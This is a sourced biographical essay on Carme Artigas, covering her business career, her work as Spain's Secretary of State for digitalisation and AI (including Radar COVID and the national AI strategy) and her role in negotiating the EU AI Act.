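# Carme Artigas: from data entrepreneur to Spain's Secretary of State for AI

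## From chemical engineering to selling a data company, up to 2019

Carme Artigas Brugal is a Spanish businesswoman and former public official. She co-founded Synergic Partners, a data consultancy that the telephone company Telefónica bought in 2015, and was Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence from January 2020 to December 2023. In that post she led the EU governments' side in the final negotiation of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. She also co-chaired a United Nations advisory body on AI. A Spanish Secretary of State ranks directly below a minister and runs one branch of a ministry's work, with no special link to foreign affairs, unlike the American Secretary of State. The government can dismiss the holder at any time. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023), the royal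 decree that ended Artigas's term, records that the minister proposed it, the Council of Ministers (the Spanish cabinet) deliberated on it, and the King signed it, as is usual.

### Training, and a biography that does not fit

Artigas trained as a chemist and chemical engineer. *The Government strengthens the area of digital transformation* (2020), the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's notice of her appointment, is the most authoritative account of her education. It lists a chemical engineering degree from the Institut Químic de Sarrià (IQS), a technical school in Barcelona, and a degree in chemical sciences from Ramon Llull University. It also lists a postgraduate qualification in industrial management from IQS and an executive course in venture capital at Berkeley's Haas School of Business. Venture capital is money that investors put into young, unlisted companies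 in return for part ownership.

The notice leaves out laboratory research in Germany. According to the bank Santander's profile *Carme Artigas*, she wrote her master's thesis with a Max Planck institute, a publicly funded research centre. Champions Speakers, an agency that books her for events, dates the work to 1991 and places it in radiation chemistry and photochemistry, which study reactions triggered by radiation and light. This looks like a student project rather than the start of a scientific career. However, *Carme Artigas Brugal*, an entry in the business directory The Org, describes her in the present tense as a researcher in the field, alongside a list of management jobs that begins in 1996.

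Harvard's Belfer Center, where she later became a senior fellow, gives a quite different account. Its page *Carme Artigas* lists her as born in Barcelona on 4 June 1971, with a degree in telecommunications engineering from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia. The evidence is heavily against the degree. Big Data Week's *Carme Artigas Brugal*, a conference biography from her years in business, already listed the same two chemistry qualifications as the ministry's notice, so they were not invented later for political office. The Belfer page also dates her appointment to a United Nations body to 2022, a year before the UN set it up.

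Her date of birth is less certain, because the ministry's notice doesn't give one. A conference speaker page, *Carme Artigas*, lists 1968 and Vilassar de Mar, a town on the coast near Barcelona. The dated list from Champions Speakers offers some indirect support, as it puts 1986 beside her engineering degree. That is almost certainly the year she began, since the thesis research came in 1991. A student born in 1968 would have turned 18 in 1986, the normal age to start university, whereas one born in 1971 would have been 15 at most. So 1968 is much more likely, though the evidence is limited to promotional pages and an inference from her likely age at university.

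The technology publisher O'Reilly credits Artigas with an MBA from Ramon Llull University, which the ministry does not list. This minor discrepancy is probably innocent, since IQS is part of that university and the MBA may be her industrial management qualification under a name that foreign readers would recognise.

### Incubators, a venture fund and online government

Artigas left chemistry and, according to Santander's profile, began her career with "a series of executive positions" at Procter & Gamble, the American household goods company. The profile gives no dates, but Champions Speakers places her postgraduate studies in 1993 and her job after Procter & Gamble in 1996, so she was probably there for about three years at most. "Executive" may overstate her seniority, since she had only recently left university.

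From 1996 to 1999, by The Org's dates, she directed the entrepreneurship programme and business incubators of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. Incubators give new companies low-cost space and advice until they can support themselves. The job involved judging and supporting young firms, and her next job did so even more.

In 1999 she became chief executive of Ericsson Innova, the Swedish telecommunications manufacturer's venture capital fund. Companies like Ericsson invest in start-ups partly for the financial return and partly to get an early look at technology that may affect their own products. *Carme Artigas*, from a second speakers' agency, Thinking Heads, describes Innova as Ericsson's first venture fund in Europe and says Artigas also helped to found an international association of wireless internet investors. Cision's *Ericsson, Industrivärden, Investor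 AB and Merrill Lynch launch USD 300 million* announced a separate, much better documented fund in 2000. Its four partners committed $75 million each and ran it from Stockholm and New York. The biographies of Artigas do not say when she left Innova. They also omit its size and the companies it backed, so her record as an investor is impossible to assess.

In her next dated post, in 2004 and 2005, she headed the public consortium behind Administració Oberta de Catalunya (AOC), or Open Administration of Catalonia. According to The Org, she drew up the regional government's strategy for electronic services there. The Generalitat de Catalunya's *L'Administració Oberta de Catalunya (AOC)* (2005), a slide presentation from June 2005, explains that under a political pact of July 2001, Catalonia's administrations were to work as a network to deliver public services more efficiently. It describes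 AOC as a shared project, distinct from the consortium and not intended as another layer of government. Artigas spent at most two years there, but the post gave her experience of joining up public offices long before she took charge of that work nationally.

### What Synergic Partners sold

Artigas then founded Synergic Partners with Jaume Agut, but sources disagree on the year. Telefónica (2015), in announcing its purchase of the company, says 2007. An official biography from her time in government, Euroamérica's *Carme Artigas*, gives 2006, as do Champions Speakers and The Org. The founders may have started work in 2006 and registered the company in 2007, but that is a guess.

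Synergic worked in what came to be known as big data, a common business term in the 2010s for storing and analysing data sets too large for ordinary databases. The usual technique was to spread the data over many computers, have each work on its portion, and combine the results. Synergic sold advice and specialists' labour rather than installable software, in areas that Telefónica lists as customer knowledge, financial governance, risk control and regulatory compliance. Its clients included the banks BBVA and Santander, the airline Iberia and Telefónica itself (Novoa, 2015, *Telefonica acquires Spanish big data consulting firm Synergic Partners*).

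Fraud prevention was one of the firm's specialities. Dorado and Pérez Martín (2016), in *Impacto de las nuevas metodologías de advanced analytics y visualización de datos*, call insurance one of the sectors where fraud is most deeply rooted. Suppose a motor insurer suspects that some of its claims are false. The relevant records are in separate systems for policies, earlier claims, payments and garage invoices. Consultants first have to combine these records and match the entries that refer to the same person (data engineering), and decide who is responsible for each record and who may see it (data governance). Analysts then take old claims whose outcome is known and look for features that the fraudulent ones share, such as a policy bought days before the accident or a telephone number that appears on several supposedly unrelated claims. A statistical model uses these features to score each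 new claim, and investigators start with the highest scores.

A high score isn't proof of fraud, since honest people also crash in their first week of cover. If the insurer raises the score needed to trigger an investigation, it will trouble fewer innocent customers but pay more cheats. The client has to make that choice, and a good consultant has to explain it. Telefónica and Novoa name Synergic's clients but don't describe any finished project or what it saved the client, so it is unclear how well Synergic did this.

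### A pioneer with €3.1 million in sales

Caja Navarra, a Spanish savings bank, bought 25% of Synergic in 2007, when the founders planned to reach €12 million in revenue in 2011. Novoa compares this target with the results for 2014, when the firm made a profit of €409,000 on sales of €3.1 million. Those sales were about a quarter of what the founders had planned for three years earlier. By late 2015 the firm had a little over 70 employees, or roughly €44,000 in 2014 sales per employee.

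Novoa concludes that either the target was too high or the business had recently done worse than hoped. The founders also set the target just before the 2008 financial crisis and Spain's long recession, which probably made it harder to reach. Synergic's profit of 13% on sales was still respectable for a small consultancy.

Several biographies of Artigas call Synergic a pioneer, but sources differ on where. Thinking Heads calls it a pioneer in Spain, Euroamérica and Santander call it a pioneer in Europe, and Telefónica (2015) calls it a pioneer worldwide. Translation may explain part of the confusion. The Spanish text of Telefónica's announcement calls Synergic "la primera consultora de España" in developing services based on big data, and *primera* can mean either the earliest or the foremost. The English version uses the second meaning, "the number one consultancy in Spain", which is a much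 bolder claim.

Low sales don't rule out calling Synergic a pioneer in the sense of being early, since early firms are often small. A Spanish company selling data analysis in 2006 or 2007 had started before the term "big data" became fashionable, so Synergic was plausibly among the first in the country, though this is not confirmed. An interview with Artigas from the newspaper *ABC*, reprinted as Telefónica's *Carme Artigas*, credits the firm with designing Spain's first big data architecture but doesn't give the client or the year.

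The case for calling Synergic a European pioneer is weaker still. Telefónica's announcement says Synergic was among the world's top 20 companies in the field, but its only outside source is a 2014 special issue of the trade magazine CIOstory, and it gives no criteria for the ranking. Nobody compares Synergic's starting date or methods with those of firms in Britain, Germany or France, and without such a comparison "European pioneer" is advertising. If the phrase is meant to suggest a leading position in the European market, Synergic's €3.1 million in sales counts strongly against it.

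### Inside Telefónica

Telefónica announced the purchase on 12 November 2015 without disclosing the price. The legal magazine Economist & Jurist reports that it acquired all of the share capital. Eduardo Navarro, speaking for Telefónica, said the company wanted to anticipate its own customers' needs better and to sell data services to other companies. By Novoa's count from LinkedIn, Telefónica already had more than 2,000 people in big data roles, so 70 more added little to its workforce, but Synergic also brought corporate clients and experience in advising them.

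In October 2016, Telefónica launched LUCA, a unit that sold data services to companies and public bodies (Telefónica, 2016). It was led by Elena Gil, whom Novoa's sources had named a year earlier as one of the main supporters of Telefónica's purchase of Synergic. LUCA sold insights from anonymised mobile network data, such as how people move around a city, and rented out computing infrastructure. Synergic supplied the consultants. Artigas stayed on as Synergic's chief executive, and the firm grew. According to an undated report by The Fast Mode, a telecommunications news site, it had more than 100 consultants in 14 countries and a first German office in Berlin. Artigas told the site that many German companies had a lot of data without being aware of its value. Thinking Heads puts her team at 150 data scientists, possibly at a later date.

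When Telefónica bought Synergic, it said the company would continue to operate independently under its founders. That arrangement lasted about three years. *Telefónica Digital España, S.L.U.* (2018), a notice in the official company gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Registro Mercantil, records that Telefónica approved a merger of Synergic into another of its subsidiaries on 26 September 2018. The subsidiary took over Synergic's assets and obligations, and Synergic ceased to exist as a company. This agrees with Euroamérica's statement that Artigas remained chief executive until the full integration at the end of 2018.

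By then she was a regular conference speaker, and some of her views bear on her later work. In the *ABC* interview she said that technology had come first, society second and regulation last, and that the order should be reversed: "Regulation should come first now." But she also said that the risks of big data could not be allowed to hold back its development, because the gains were greater. She did not explain what should happen when a rule does hold it back. She was more sweeping on privacy, saying that big data "goes after large patterns, not personal identities". This is a fair description of LUCA's statistics on crowds, but not of fraud detection, which aims to find individual claims and claimants worth investigating.

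She also campaigned to bring more women into the field. Stanford University held its first Women in Data Science conference in November 2015 and then invited other cities to hold their own. Synergic organised the first one in Madrid about two years later, with Artigas as the programme's ambassador. According to The Standard CIO, she argued there that women made up only 30% of people working in digital jobs, and that this mattered for everyone because these were the people deciding the future. She added that data teams needed diversity of culture and gender as well as analytical skill. The same article quotes her as saying that women are more flexible than men and better at handling uncertainty. That generalisation is much more doubtful, and she offered no evidence for it.

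After leaving Telefónica, Artigas advised company boards. She had joined the advisory council of Llorente y Cuenca (LLYC), a communications and public affairs consultancy, in December 2018, and returned to the firm after her time in government. In 2019 she joined the technology board of Leonisa Europe, part of a Colombian clothing group. The ministry's January 2020 notice of her appointment as Secretary of State also lists a seat on the board of the Spanish Association of Directors, membership of a data innovation network at Columbia University, and work with the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank on international affairs.

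## Running Spain's first Secretariat for digitalisation and AI, 2020 to 2023

In January 2020 the Council of Ministers appointed Artigas as Spain's first Secretary of State for digitalisation and AI. Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, had just formed a coalition government, and Artigas reported to Nadia Calviño, the minister for economic affairs and digital transformation. Sánchez's previous government had a single Secretariat of State for digital policy, which the new government split in two. According to Calviño's ministry, Roberto Sánchez, a career official, took telecommunications networks, including 5G. Artigas took the digitalisation of the economy, society and the state.

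Artigas first appeared before the economic affairs committee of the lower house on 17 March 2021 to explain her work. She told the deputies she had started with a blank sheet of paper (Congreso de los Diputados, 2021). This was partly true, since she had to create units for AI, the data economy, digital society and digital talent, but she had inherited 115 people from the old Secretariat.

### What the Secretariat controlled

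BOE's *Real Decreto 147/2021, de 9 de marzo* (2021), a royal decree in the official state gazette, lists the bodies under Artigas. The General Secretariat of Digital Administration, which ran the digital transformation of central government, had moved from another ministry when she was appointed. Red.es, a public company that she chaired, channelled money into training, start-ups and small firms. The ministry also supervised INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, through her Secretariat of State.

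Artigas's powers over cybersecurity were narrower than INCIBE's name suggests. INCIBE helped companies and citizens, including through a free telephone line, 017. The National Cryptologic Centre, part of the intelligence service, was mainly responsible for protecting the government's own systems. At the hearing, several deputies pressed Artigas about ransomware that had just paralysed the state employment service, which pays unemployment benefits. She answered that the centre was responsible for that protection, although her digital administration staff were working around the clock to restore the machines.

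For its first year the Secretariat had no directorate-general, the level at which a Spanish ministry normally carries out its policies. The March 2021 decree created one and made it responsible for the AI strategy, digital skills and rules on AI. The decree also allowed someone from outside the civil service to lead the directorate, on the grounds that the job required knowledge of private industry.

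### The free app from Telefónica

The government declared a state of alarm over COVID-19 on 14 March 2020, two months after Artigas's appointment. The Ministry of Health soon instructed the Secretariat to build an app that let people check their own symptoms. The Secretariat turned to Telefónica, her former employer, for the app.

The two sides signed an agreement on 4 April, published in BOE's *Resolución de 30 de abril de 2020* (2020). It covered the symptom checker AsistenciaCOVID19, not the later contact-tracing app Radar COVID. Telefónica's subsidiary Telefónica Digital would host and run the app for an initial three months and give the state the rights to the app's code. The app handled sensitive data, including names, identity numbers, addresses, symptoms and the user's location at registration and at each check.

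The agreement states that it creates no financial obligations between the parties "by itself", so Telefónica was not paid under it, though the wording leaves room for separate contracts. The state also agreed to cover the company against liability arising from the app's code.

Elena Gil, who had led LUCA during Artigas's years at Telefónica, signed for the company. Fernando de Pablo, the head of digital administration, signed for the Secretariat under delegated powers. Artigas's connection to Telefónica is relevant, but the service is weak evidence of favouritism because it was free and came in the first weeks of a pandemic.

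### How Radar COVID worked

The Radar COVID app warned people who had been near someone infected. La Moncloa's *Mobile warning app of Radar COVID spread passes test phase* (2020), a release from the prime minister's office, explains that each phone broadcast a random identifier by Bluetooth and changed it periodically, and that two phones with the app stored each other's identifiers when they stayed within two metres for at least 15 minutes.

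A user who tested positive could get a single-use code from the health service and enter it in the app. The phone then sent its own keys for up to the past 14 days to a central server. Other phones regularly downloaded these keys, used them to check whether they had stored any identifiers broadcast by that phone, and showed a warning if they found a match.

Because the matching took place on each phone, no authority needed to know who had met whom. But the release's claim that the process used no server and recorded no data is overstated, because the keys could not have reached the other phones without a server.

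The code was the app's main weakness. It prevented false alarms by people who were not infected, but the app could do nothing unless Spain's regional health services handed out codes.

### The trial on La Gomera

The Secretariat tested the app from 29 June to 31 July 2020 in San Sebastián de La Gomera, a Canary Islands town with about 10,000 residents, visitors and commuters. Promoters recruited users in the streets and on ferries, and gave some of them codes for simulated infections. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) later quoted the Secretariat's report on the trial at length in its ruling *Recurso de reposición Nº RR/00189/2022*.

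La Moncloa's release announced that the trial had easily met its target of 3,000 participants. The evidence for this is thin. Anyone in Spain could download the app, and the Secretariat could not tell which of the roughly 58,000 downloads came from the town. It therefore built up an estimate:

- Promoters had directly helped with 924 downloads.
- The Secretariat had invited 758 public employees to take part. It assumed that 61% did so and that each brought in three other people, which gave about 1,850 users.
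- It assumed that publicity had persuaded another 2% of the population, or 200 people.
- It counted all 241 clicks on a download link as downloads.

The total is 3,215, which the Secretariat called a minimum. More than half of it depends on the assumption about public employees, so it could easily be too high. Even so, the estimate is below the target of about 3,500 given in the same report.

The other results were encouraging. On average, 83% of users kept the app active, and 61% of those who received a code entered it. The app found 6.4 close contacts for each invented case, compared with 3.5 for human contact tracers in the Canary Islands. But the Secretariat acknowledged in its report that such heavy local promotion could not be repeated nationally. More seriously, because promoters handed out the codes, the trial showed little about whether a busy health service would do so, and this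 step later failed.

Artigas told Congress that *Nature* had recognised Spain as a European leader in the technology. The government also credited *Nature* in its later account of the trial, but linked to *Nature Communications*, a separate journal from the same publisher.

### Few codes, few warnings

The Secretariat handed the app to the regions on 1 September 2020. By March 2021, Artigas said, downloads had reached 18% of the population, the fourth-highest level in Europe. Users had entered more than 55,000 codes, and about 150,000 people had received a warning.

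Juan Luis Pedreño, speaking for the conservative People's Party, replied that only 2% of COVID-19 cases had gone through the app, which made it "absolutely useless". Artigas did not dispute the 2%, but called it a misleading average. She said the share was 18% in regions that had used the system and zero in those that had not. She praised Galicia, the Basque Country, Cantabria, and Castile and León, and said that Madrid had joined late and that Catalonia and Valencia had not adopted the codes.

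Her figures make the problem look worse. If the share was 18% in some regions and zero in the rest, an average of 2% means that the participating regions had only about one in nine of Spain's cases, and the app played no part in the others.

Even with a perfect supply of codes, the app would have worked only when both people in an encounter had it. If 18% of people have it and they mix at random, both have it in only about 3% of encounters (0.18 × 0.18). The real figure may have been higher, since families and friends often make similar choices, or lower, since some people download an app and then delete it.

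Artigas also claimed that Radar COVID had saved Spain from needing 25,000 human contact tracers. She argued that a human tracer finds at most two contacts per case, while the app finds six. But the figure of six came from La Gomera. In national use, by her own figures, each code led to about three warnings, fewer than the 3.5 contacts that human tracers had found in the Canary Islands. Each tracer also handles many cases, so the number of codes cannot be converted into a number of jobs in this way.

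Her case on cost was better. She contrasted about €300,000 for developing the app with €20 million for its German counterpart. Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2021), a written answer to a deputy's question, gives a fuller list of contracts, before tax:

| Contract | Value |
|---|---|
| Development and trial | €273,172 |
| Maintenance, support and improvements | €1,438,100 |
| Advertising material | €28,459 |
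| Advertising campaign | €1,790,415 |

The contracts total about €3.5 million, and just over half of that was for advertising. Actual payments may have differed. The app was still cheap by German standards, but it cost far more than the figure she gave for its development.

Artigas defended the app as technically impeccable and said that her responsibility ended when she delivered a working product to the regions. Pedreño asked whether the project would have been for nobody if no region had adopted it. Artigas was right that she could not order regional health services to issue codes, and that many were overwhelmed. But her team knew that the regions controlled health care when they designed the app, so getting the codes to patients was part of the problem they had to solve. She herself said that the great obstacles to new technology are cultural rather than technical. The government closed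 the app in 2022.

### The data protection agency's warning

On 18 February 2022 the data protection agency, the AEPD, issued the Secretariat a formal warning, without a fine, for breaching the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The breaches concerned transparency, the information given to users, privacy in the app's design, arrangements with contractors and risk assessment.

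The main dispute was whether the Secretariat had acted as a "controller", which under EU law decides why and how to use personal data, or as a "processor", which handles the data on a controller's behalf. The Secretariat maintained that it had only been a processor for the health authorities. The agency agreed that this should have been its role, but found that it had acted as controller from May to August 2020. It had expanded the app's aims, chosen the technical system and hired the technology company Indra without the authorisation that a processor needs.

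The Secretariat appealed, arguing that the infections in the trial were invented, that use was voluntary, and that it had assessed the privacy risks before the app handled any real health data. The AEPD answered that the phones and their users were real, and that coded identifiers still count as personal data. Simply installing the app gave it access to information on the phone. The risk assessment dated from August, after the trial had ended, but the law requires one before processing starts. The agency rejected the appeal, finding no new facts or legal arguments in it.

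The failure was in legal responsibility and preparation. The ruling doesn't show that Radar COVID secretly tracked people, and the app's decentralised design did protect privacy. The ruling is still awkward for Artigas because her ministry had announced in June 2020 that the app met every European privacy guarantee, and she presented respect for digital rights as a distinctive part of Spain's policy.

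### The AI strategy and the €11 billion

The government presented Artigas's National AI Strategy in December 2020. It promised up to €600 million of public investment over three years. She described its six lines to Congress:

| Line | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | €275 million | A network of centres of excellence |
| Skills and talent | €42 million | A programme to attract specialists |
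| Data and computing | €42 million | Supercomputing, data for the common good |
| AI in companies | €133 million | Energy-efficient "green algorithms" |
| AI in public administration | €100 million | A laboratory for government technology |
| Ethics and regulation | No figure given | A digital rights charter, a quality seal for AI |

The five budgets add up to €592 million, which leaves at most €8 million, little over 1% of the total, for ethics and regulation, the part of the strategy that she emphasised most in public. Regulation costs less than supercomputers, so the small share does not prove that she neglected it, but most of the strategy's budget was for research and business.

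The AI plan was also the smallest of four that she said would mobilise more than €11 billion over three years. The others assigned €3.75 billion to digital skills, nearly €5 billion to small and medium-sized firms, and €2.6 billion to public administration. AI accounted for about 5% of the money. Other ministries controlled some of the rest, including large sums for schools and €600 million for regional and local government.

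These figures are for promised spending. Most of the money was to come from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and none of that had arrived by the time of the hearing. Txema Guijarro, of the left-wing governing party Unidas Podemos, warned that Spain had long struggled to spend its European funds. Artigas replied that a new decree had cut some of the red tape and that the rules now allowed more time. She also said she would manage €3.07 billion in 2021 alone, but that budget is the amount she was authorised to spend and does not show how much reached laboratories or small firms.

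Pedreño complained that after a year there were only plans and strategies. Artigas answered in March 2021 that she had drawn up all four plans in nine months, during a pandemic and while building a team, and that she could not yet account for results because the Secretariat had had no money. Her answer was fair at that point, and she added that from then on the deputies could and should hold her to account.

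### Were her staff leaving?

The People's Party had also asked her to explain a "wave" of departures. Pedreño said more than 20 people in positions of trust had left since May 2020. Rodrigo Jiménez, of the far-right party Vox, suggested that either her standards were too high for her staff or she was too authoritarian.

"There is no exodus," Artigas replied, "and much less a brain drain." She said 50 people had left, twice as many as her critics had counted, but 95 had joined. Some officials lacked the skills for the new work, she said, and others had moved to better-paid posts in ministries that wanted their digital experience. María de los Ángeles Marra, a deputy from the governing Socialist Party, gave similar totals of 94 arrivals and 55 moves, and put the staff at 492.

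The staffing figures show that the Secretariat wasn't emptying, but not why people left. About 50 departures from a staff of nearly 500 would be ordinary turnover, but a serious loss of experience if most were among the 115 people Artigas had inherited. Neither side gave that breakdown. Her explanation that people left because of promotions and changing needs is plausible, and so is the suspicion that some found her hard to work for. She called the project "very demanding".

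She was less convincing when she defended her management experience by saying she had built a company of a thousand people. The highest figure given for her team at Synergic is 150.

### From plans to laws and grants

Several of the projects she described in 2021 went ahead. The government adopted the digital rights charter that July. It includes privacy, protection from discrimination by algorithms, and the right not to be located and profiled. The charter states principles but has no legal force of its own, so citizens cannot rely on it alone in court.

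The "digital toolkit" for small firms became Kit Digital, a grant scheme that opened in 2022 and pays for basics such as websites and management software. Artigas had set aside more than €3 billion for this kind of help and hoped the wider plan would reach at least 1.5 million firms. That is about €2,000 per firm, enough to pay for a website but not to change how a firm works. Opposition deputies objected that many owners were struggling to survive and had more urgent needs. She replied that the government had to help firms both survive and digitalise, and pointed out that bars had switched to digital menus during the pandemic without state aid.

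The start-up law, which gives young, innovative companies tax advantages and simpler procedures, took longer than Artigas expected. She told Congress that it would go to the Council of Ministers in May 2021, but parliament did not pass it until December 2022.

Two later measures gave Spain an early start on the EU's AI Act. In August 2023 the government approved the statute of AESIA, a new agency in A Coruña to supervise AI. In November it set up a trial scheme in which companies could test their systems against the Act's draft requirements, with guidance from the authorities. The Act became law only after Artigas had left, so AESIA's value as a supervisor depends on what it has done since.

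### The case for and against her domestic record

Her supporters can point out that in less than four years she turned half of an old Secretariat into a working department and secured a large share of the European recovery money for digital policy. The start-up law, Kit Digital and AESIA continued after she left office. She also kept public services running in the worst weeks of the pandemic, when her staff had to put death certificates online within days so that bereaved families did not have to collect them in person.

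Her critics have the stronger case on results. Radar COVID was the one project for which she had detailed figures by March 2021, and she used them poorly, taking credit for the technology while blaming the regions for its failure. The privacy ruling later found basic legal mistakes in how her department had launched it. The size of the €11 billion budget is not a measure of success, and Kit Digital in particular should be judged by whether small firms became more productive. Artigas was good at founding institutions, but there is much weaker evidence that her programmes changed how Spain's companies and citizens use technology.

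## Negotiating the EU AI Act and leaving government, 2023

As Secretary of State, Artigas did her most consequential work in Brussels, where she led the Council of the European Union's side in the final talks on the AI Act. The Council is where the member governments negotiate and pass laws, and Spain held its presidency from July to December 2023.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels by how much harm they could do (Baccini, 2023, *The world's first legislation on artificial intelligence developments and uses*). Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, have no new duties. Limited-risk systems have light duties, such as disclosing that AI generated a picture. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, need technical documentation, checks on their data and an entry in an EU database. The Act bans uses in the top level, such as governments scoring citizens on their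 behaviour. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The Council and the European Parliament then had to agree on a single text in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The country holding the Council presidency negotiates for all 27 governments, so Artigas couldn't simply pursue Spain's preferences. She had to start from a position that the governments had adopted on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. That was almost seven months before Spain's presidency began and only six days after the release of ChatGPT. She could depart from it only as far as the other governments allowed, because their ambassadors set her mandate and their ministers would vote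 on the result.

### Rules or codes for foundation models

ChatGPT exposed a gap in the Commission's draft, which classified AI mainly by its use. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, have no single use. The same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The negotiators had to decide whether to impose duties only on companies that put these models to risky uses, or also on the companies that build them.

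Parliament wanted binding duties for the builders of AI models. The Spanish presidency proposed stricter rules for the models likely to have the greatest impact. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of rules, and no penalties at first, according to *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, a report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt European start-ups such as France's Mistral. This was a reasonable worry, since legal and testing costs are harder for a small firm to bear than for Google. But a code without penalties depends on companies' goodwill. It also leaves a problem for their customers, because an insurer that builds a claims tool on someone else's model can test the tool but can't see what data went into the model or repair a fault inside it.

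The dispute nearly ended the talks. At a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked for the proposed approach to foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out (IAPP, 2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser on Parliament's side, told the news service of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the chance of the law passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". Within a week his estimate was back to 50%, as Spain was negotiating directly with the dissenting governments.

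France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the Act. Passing it in the Council required at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, and these three have nearly half the population between them. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, they still did not support the Spanish approach when the 27 ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December to revise the mandate.

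Four days after that meeting, Artigas told ministers that her mandate was "sufficiently concrete but also broad" (Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023)). She admitted that some of the governments' positions were still far from Parliament's. The breadth of the mandate let her trade one issue against another during the night without asking 27 governments about every sentence.

### Police cameras that recognise faces

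The other major dispute was over remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. For example, cameras in a railway station could compare every passing face with a list of people the police are looking for. The system might find a kidnapped child, but it would also have to scan thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything, and the same cameras could identify people on their way to a protest.

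The Commission's draft prohibited police from using live biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. Parliament wanted a complete ban, while member governments wanted more exceptions. France led a push to exempt all military and defence systems, including those run by private contractors. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said Parliament could not concede too much to law enforcement without risking a surveillance state.

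On this issue Artigas was on the side that wanted weaker limits. She has often described the Act as a defence of citizens' rights, but her job in the negotiations was to defend the governments' position, whatever her own view.

### The last trilogue

The final meeting began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. Expectations were so high that the Council's website briefly announced an agreement that had not been reached. By early Thursday the negotiators had provisional terms for tools such as ChatGPT, people familiar with the talks told Fortune (2023), but they still could not agree on the use of AI in policing. They stopped at 1pm, after 22 hours. "We are exhausted. We cannot go on like that," one participant told Reuters.

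They resumed at 9am on Friday and reached a deal shortly before midnight. The two sessions lasted about 37 hours in total, the figure Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, gave that night in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). Artigas later wrote that the talks took 38 hours, the first 27 without a break or sleep. Her total is close to Breton's, but the 27 hours don't fit the recorded times of the first session.

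Negotiators had little time, because Spain's presidency ended on 31 December and Parliament faced elections in June 2024. Artigas goes too far when she says in her essay *Del Reglamento Europeo de la IA hacia la necesaria gobernanza global* (2024) that without a deal under Spain there would probably never have been one. IAPP expected a failure to delay the law by at least a year, with a new Parliament, new commissioners and a Hungarian presidency. Such a delay could have weakened the Act or killed it, but nobody can know whether it would have.

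The deadline left the negotiators well under two hours for each of the 21 unresolved issues. Iverna McGowan of the Centre for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, urged them during the talks not to make "a deal for a deal's sake".

### What each side conceded

The negotiators settled on a text for foundation models that was close to a compromise the Commission had proposed. All developers would have to publish a summary of the material used to train their models. Those whose models posed "systemic risks" would also have to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they found, protect the models against hackers, and report serious incidents and energy use.

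A model would fall into the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. That many calculations would take 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion per second, about 12 days at full speed. The threshold is easy to check but crude, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

France, Germany and Italy got their codes, but only as a way for companies to comply with the rules. Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, were largely exempt unless they posed systemic risks or were part of a high-risk product. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach had prevailed. It did on the binding duties, but the Spanish presidency got the division it had wanted between ordinary and high-impact models.

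The governments got more of what they wanted on security. Police could use live face recognition to look for victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a specific terrorist threat, or to find people suspected of certain listed serious crimes. They would need judicial authorisation, and the search would be limited in time and place. In an emergency, they could also use a high-risk tool that had not passed the normal checks. Military systems were exempt, even when contractors ran them.

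In return, Parliament obtained a longer list of bans. The bans cover indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, reading emotions in workplaces and schools, and some forms of predicting who will commit a crime. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks and hospitals, would also have to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before using it.

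### Did she secure the law's approval?

Artigas left office before the EU approved the AI Act, though promotional biographies often credit her with securing its approval. The December deal was provisional. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) pointed out that officials still had weeks of drafting to do and that it was unclear how Germany would act. The member states' ambassadors endorsed the text in February 2024, under Belgium's presidency. Parliament passed it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

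She also shared the work with the Commission, which wrote the original law and the compromise on foundation models, and with Benifei and his fellow negotiator Dragoș Tudorache, who won several of the bans. Breton told TIME (2024) that he had been the "honest broker" between the parties, a description Council presidencies usually give of themselves.

ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, makes the more defensible claim that she had "a crucial role in advancing" the Act. She led the Council's team at the talks, which went from near collapse to a deal in four weeks while Spain was mediating. This is good evidence that the presidency mattered, but weaker evidence that Artigas herself did, because Spanish diplomats and the Commission were working on the same problem.

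### Her case for a binding law

To explain why she wanted a law, Artigas presents Europe in her essay as a "third way" between a model in which a handful of companies hold the data and the technology, and one in which governments use them for surveillance and social control. She writes that the Act is a moral standard as well as a legal one, because it sets out what Europeans will not accept even if it is technically possible.

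Artigas considers voluntary codes useful but insufficient. In late 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies published a code of conduct, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain issued a joint declaration. She complains that these efforts focused on long-term threats to human existence and neglected existing harms such as discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). She is a little unfair to Biden's order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which supports her wider point that a law is harder to undo.

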